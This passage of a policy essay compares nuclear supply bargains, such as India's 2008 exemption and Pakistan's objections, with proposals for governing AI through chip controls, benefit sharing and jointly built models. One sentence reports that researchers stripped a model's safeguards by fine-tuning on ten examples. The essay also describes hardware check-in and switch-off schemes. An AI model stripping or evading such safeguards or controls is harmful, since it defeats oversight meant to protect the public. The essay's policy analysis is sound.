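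For decades India argued from principle, accusing the suppliers of discrimination, and gained little by it. India succeeded when the United States decided that it wanted India as a partner, so if the accusation was a bargaining tool, it was a poor one.

India's later statements fit an objection to its own exclusion rather than to exclusion in general. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), the prime minister welcomed the end of "the technology denial regime", which had ended only for India. The day before, in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) had backed efforts to keep enrichment technology from states without it and said India was interested in becoming a supplier. The Wire's *India's 300 Page Application for NSG Membership* reports that when India applied to join the group in May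 2016, its foreign secretary, S. Jaishankar, wrote that it "recognises the important contributions" the suppliers had made. Ten years later, as foreign minister, Jaishankar defended every nation's right to develop its own AI models.

In June 2011, nuclear suppliers tightened their enrichment rules in a way that favoured members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Issue of Nuclear Enrichment and Reprocessing (ENR) Technology*, India's foreign minister, Krishna, told parliament that India's exemption gave it "a special status" and that he expected suppliers to honour the exemption. He did not attack the new rule as discriminatory, and he was confident that the nuclear order would keep evolving "in India's favour".

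India did keep part of its old complaint. Mukherjee repeated its call for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons by a fixed date, and Krishna ruled out joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India may also have changed its mind about the spread of nuclear technology after watching China help Pakistan, which would be a good reason to stop attacking the suppliers. Still, a government that had objected to unequal rules on principle would probably not have promised to apply one to countries in the position India had once been in.

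### Pakistan and the oil exporters

Pakistan criticized India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA but also sought the same terms for itself. In a July 2008 letter to the IAEA's board, Pakistan's ambassador warned that India could divert imported fuel to weapons and that the agreement might start an arms race. The ambassador also demanded that the agreement serve as a model for other states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Varadarajan 2008, *IAEA safeguards grant India nuclear weapons status*). Pakistan's foreign secretary told Indian officials that there was "nothing personal" in this and that his country was acting in its national interest.

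Pakistan then raised the grievance at the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus-based negotiating body in Geneva, where it was blocking talks on a treaty to stop the production of bomb material. In January 2011 its ambassador, Zamir Akram, said that American support for India's entry to the suppliers' group had strengthened Pakistan's opposition, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan to block progress at the CD* (2011). He later said that an exemption like India's might address Pakistan's concern, Zughni reported in *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again*. In May 2016 Pakistan applied to join the suppliers' group, a week after India did, according to IDSA (2016), an Indian defence institute.

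A government that says what it wants in return is bargaining. But Pakistan also has an objection that no exemption would remove, because a treaty that stopped only future production would preserve India's lead in bomb material. Pakistan was still making this objection in October 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024). Nobody has resolved the objection, so Pakistan's position could not be tested as India's was.

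Oil exporters have made more doubtful use of the shared principle that developing countries should have lighter duties. The 1992 climate convention grouped Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar with the developing countries and required members to consider the needs of states that depend on exporting fossil fuels. The Kyoto Protocol gave them no emissions targets. Saudi Arabia still spent years seeking compensation for the oil income it might lose because of rich countries' cuts, which a government that only wanted the rich to act first should have welcomed. Saudi Arabia is wealthy and emits more carbon dioxide per person than the United States, so its claim to lighter duties is weak.

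That does not weaken the claim of Bangladesh, which cites the same principle and emits less than one tonne per person. A complaint can be self-serving and still correct. A speaker's motive is a reason to discount claims that others can't check, such as those about his fears or intentions, but anyone can check a country's emissions or read a treaty's terms. A complaint is also more credible when someone with less to gain makes it too. Pakistan had an interest in opposing India's exemption, but Ireland, Austria and New Zealand had much less at stake and also thought it weakened the rules.

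A messenger who wants agreement may not need to know whether a government's stated fear of exclusion is sincere. An offer of access should satisfy both a government that has this fear and one that is only pretending to have it. It will not satisfy a government that wants a share in writing the rules.

### What the AI proposals offer

The usual model for such an offer is the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both cited it as an example for AI. Many proposals copy mainly the inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would use limits built into chips, a global chip register, licences and production quotas to stop training runs above a set size. All these measures restrict or track computing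 power, so a country such as Indonesia would gain little from them besides safety.

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", comes closer to a bargain. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to share civil nuclear technology. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from states that stayed out. These commitments do not specify who would check that the benefits were shared. The threat to outsiders resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but the promise to share benefits has no stated sum, whereas the Montreal fund had one.

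Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, works out a bargain in more detail in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that restricting open-weight models may undermine safety. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so downloading a model that someone else has trained is one of the few ways most governments can run AI on their own terms. Gomes expects that if rich countries closed off this route without offering a supervised alternative, users would turn to unmonitored tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules.

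Gomes's evidence shows that people get round restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. But smuggled chips cost more and arrive in smaller numbers than legal ones, and office workers' use of a banned chatbot is weak evidence of what a ministry in Jakarta would do. Gomes has not shown that evasion outweighs what the restrictions prevent.

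He also points out that researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and that the method worked on a closed model as well as an open one. But the company that hosts a closed model can inspect such training and block it.

Gomes proposes controlling the chips and leaving the models open. Development banks and special funds would subsidise chips for public services in poorer countries. The chips would contain a tamper-resistant processor that keeps a signed record of large training runs and restricts the hardware if the owner misses a regular check-in. Bodies under the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or the South American bloc Mercosur would do the checking. A group of states would have to agree before anyone could switch chips off.

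*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, proposes that mid-sized economies build models jointly so that no member has to ask for access. They wrote after the American order of June 2026 cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO from a model that both had been using for ten days. Members would pool chips, electricity, data and researchers, and train models across data centres in several countries. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon power. But Europe has only about a tenth of America's computing capacity for AI, and nobody has yet used the newest distributed training methods at the scale of the largest models.

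Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's proposed partnership suits India or Brazil better than Malawi, which has little to contribute. It would also add another builder of frontier models without requiring anyone to refrain from building them. They concede that the partnership would not put safety first by default, but its members could at least decide how to train and test their models, which customers cannot do.

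The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) offers help with adoption. (Global Majority is another name for the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) Its proposals came out of a September 2025 workshop with experts from rich and poor countries, five months before the New Delhi summit. They include:

- shared public infrastructure for AI, with India's national supercomputers hosting multilingual models and giving partner countries computing credits;
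- a review, led by researchers from the Global Majority, of the harms and benefits of AI already in use there;
- patent pools and cheaper licences, like those that widened access to medicines;
- coalitions of countries with the same needs, such as computing power or skills.

The recipients would accept standards on safety, consent and inclusion but would not have to limit frontier AI. The offer is therefore closer to aid than to a bargain, and a government could take everything offered and still oppose a pause.

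### Who can take the offer back

A government that relies on a foreign model to run its hospitals and tax offices has to consider the risk that the supplier will withdraw it. Suppose access to the best American model would be worth 10 a year to Nigeria, and the local and open models it could use instead are worth 4. If the supplier cuts off access, Nigeria loses the 10 and suffers disruption that costs it another 20. With a yearly chance *p* of a cut-off, the offer is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, or 10 − 30*p*. Nigeria should accept only if that exceeds 4, so *p* must be below 20 per cent.

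With these invented numbers, a notice period that reduced the loss from disruption from 20 to 5 would raise the tolerable chance to 40 per cent. Even if Nigeria fully accepts that AI is dangerous, its opinion of the messenger affects the decision through *p*.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India did fairly well by this measure. The group decides by consensus, so one friendly member could stop it from ending nuclear trade with India. Each government could still refuse to sell, and American law would normally end American nuclear trade with India after an Indian nuclear test, but France and Russia were also ready to sell.

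| Offer | What the recipient gets | What it accepts | Who checks | Who can withdraw the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suppliers' exemption for India | Fuel, reactors and equipment | Inspection of civil sites, export controls, no tests | The IAEA, at civil sites only | Each supplier for its own sales, the group only by consensus |
| Chips for Peace | A share of AI's benefits | Regulation of frontier AI at home | Left open | The states that control the chips |
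| Gomes's supervised chips | Subsidised chips and open models | Signed records and regular check-ins | Regional bodies | A group of states for chips already delivered, any supplier for new ones |
| Shared models | Models that the members own | Costs and joint decisions | The members | The members together |
| Oxford's proposals | Open models, data, computing credits | Standards on safety and consent | A review of harms, without inspections | Nobody for downloaded models, the host for credits |

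An open-weight model is the only offer in the table that nobody can withdraw. Gomes's switch-off rule protects a country against one hostile government, but the signatures it requires could come from several governments that all defer to the United States. The rule also doesn't cover the next generation of chips, which Nvidia could refuse to sell or the American government could block from sale.

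### Scarcity, danger and broken promises

Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that offering access in return for restraint cannot work for AI because it has no equivalent of enriched uranium. A suppliers' cartel needs to control something that nobody can get elsewhere. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) accepts that advanced chips come closest, since the Taiwanese company that makes most of them depends on one Dutch company's machines. But smugglers move chips, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a model needs. The finished model is also a file, which can be copied.

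The objection holds for finished models and in the long run, but it is less convincing for the chips that companies now need to train the largest models. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia if they could easily do without them. The suppliers' lead in chips may be temporary, so those who want to trade access for restraint may have more to offer now than later.

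The same critics note that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance. A supplier could therefore make a safer offer by sharing a slightly older model. But a government can often download a model nearly as good for free, so it is unlikely to give up much in return.

Hatz defends the comparison on narrower grounds. In her review, she finds that researchers use nuclear history to describe strategic problems precisely, to learn what failed and to widen the range of policies that people take seriously, none of which requires the two technologies to be alike. One lesson for offers of AI safety expertise comes from Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each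 side risked exposing sensitive information. An American laboratory could teach Kenyan evaluators to run standard tests without much risk, but showing them how its own safeguards work would be harder.

Another objection is that sharing a capability may spread the danger, and nuclear history supports it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that foreigners had supplied for peaceful purposes. For AI, the features that make access dependable also tend to make it dangerous. If Nigeria uses a hosted model, the owner can monitor it and switch it off, which makes it relatively safe for everyone else but leaves Nigeria's access insecure. A downloaded model would give Nigeria more secure access but put others at greater risk.

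Gomes's chips are meant to resolve this dilemma but are still some way from doing so. Older chips without the new processors will keep running for years, and small models run on ordinary computers that no such scheme would cover. Existing methods of sealing a model inside secure hardware mostly use general-purpose processors, which run models about twelve times more slowly than AI chips.

Governments also remember earlier promises. The nuclear powers' commitment to disarm is the best-known example, and the 2008 exemption is another. Bush had promised Singh "full" civil nuclear cooperation. To win a quick vote in Congress, his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, promised a House committee chairman that the United States would give its "highest priority" to stopping enrichment exports to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India. The suppliers adopted such a rule three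 years later. The United States, France and Russia then assured India that its exemption still stood.

Even when suppliers keep a promise, it can take a long time to deliver anything. In *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, Dutta (2026) reported on the sale in July 2026, nearly 18 years after the exemption had made it possible. India is still waiting to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In June, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to its membership (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

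An AI agreement could protect poorer countries by making their duties depend on delivery of the promised benefits, as the ozone treaty did in practice. Kenya, for example, might agree to report shipments of advanced chips for as long as the supplier gave its hospitals access to a tested model. This would work for a reporting duty because a lapse would do little harm and Kenya could resume reporting at any time. It would work poorly for a ban on training models that could cause a catastrophe, because the ban would lapse during a dispute between governments, when they would be least able to agree on a new one.
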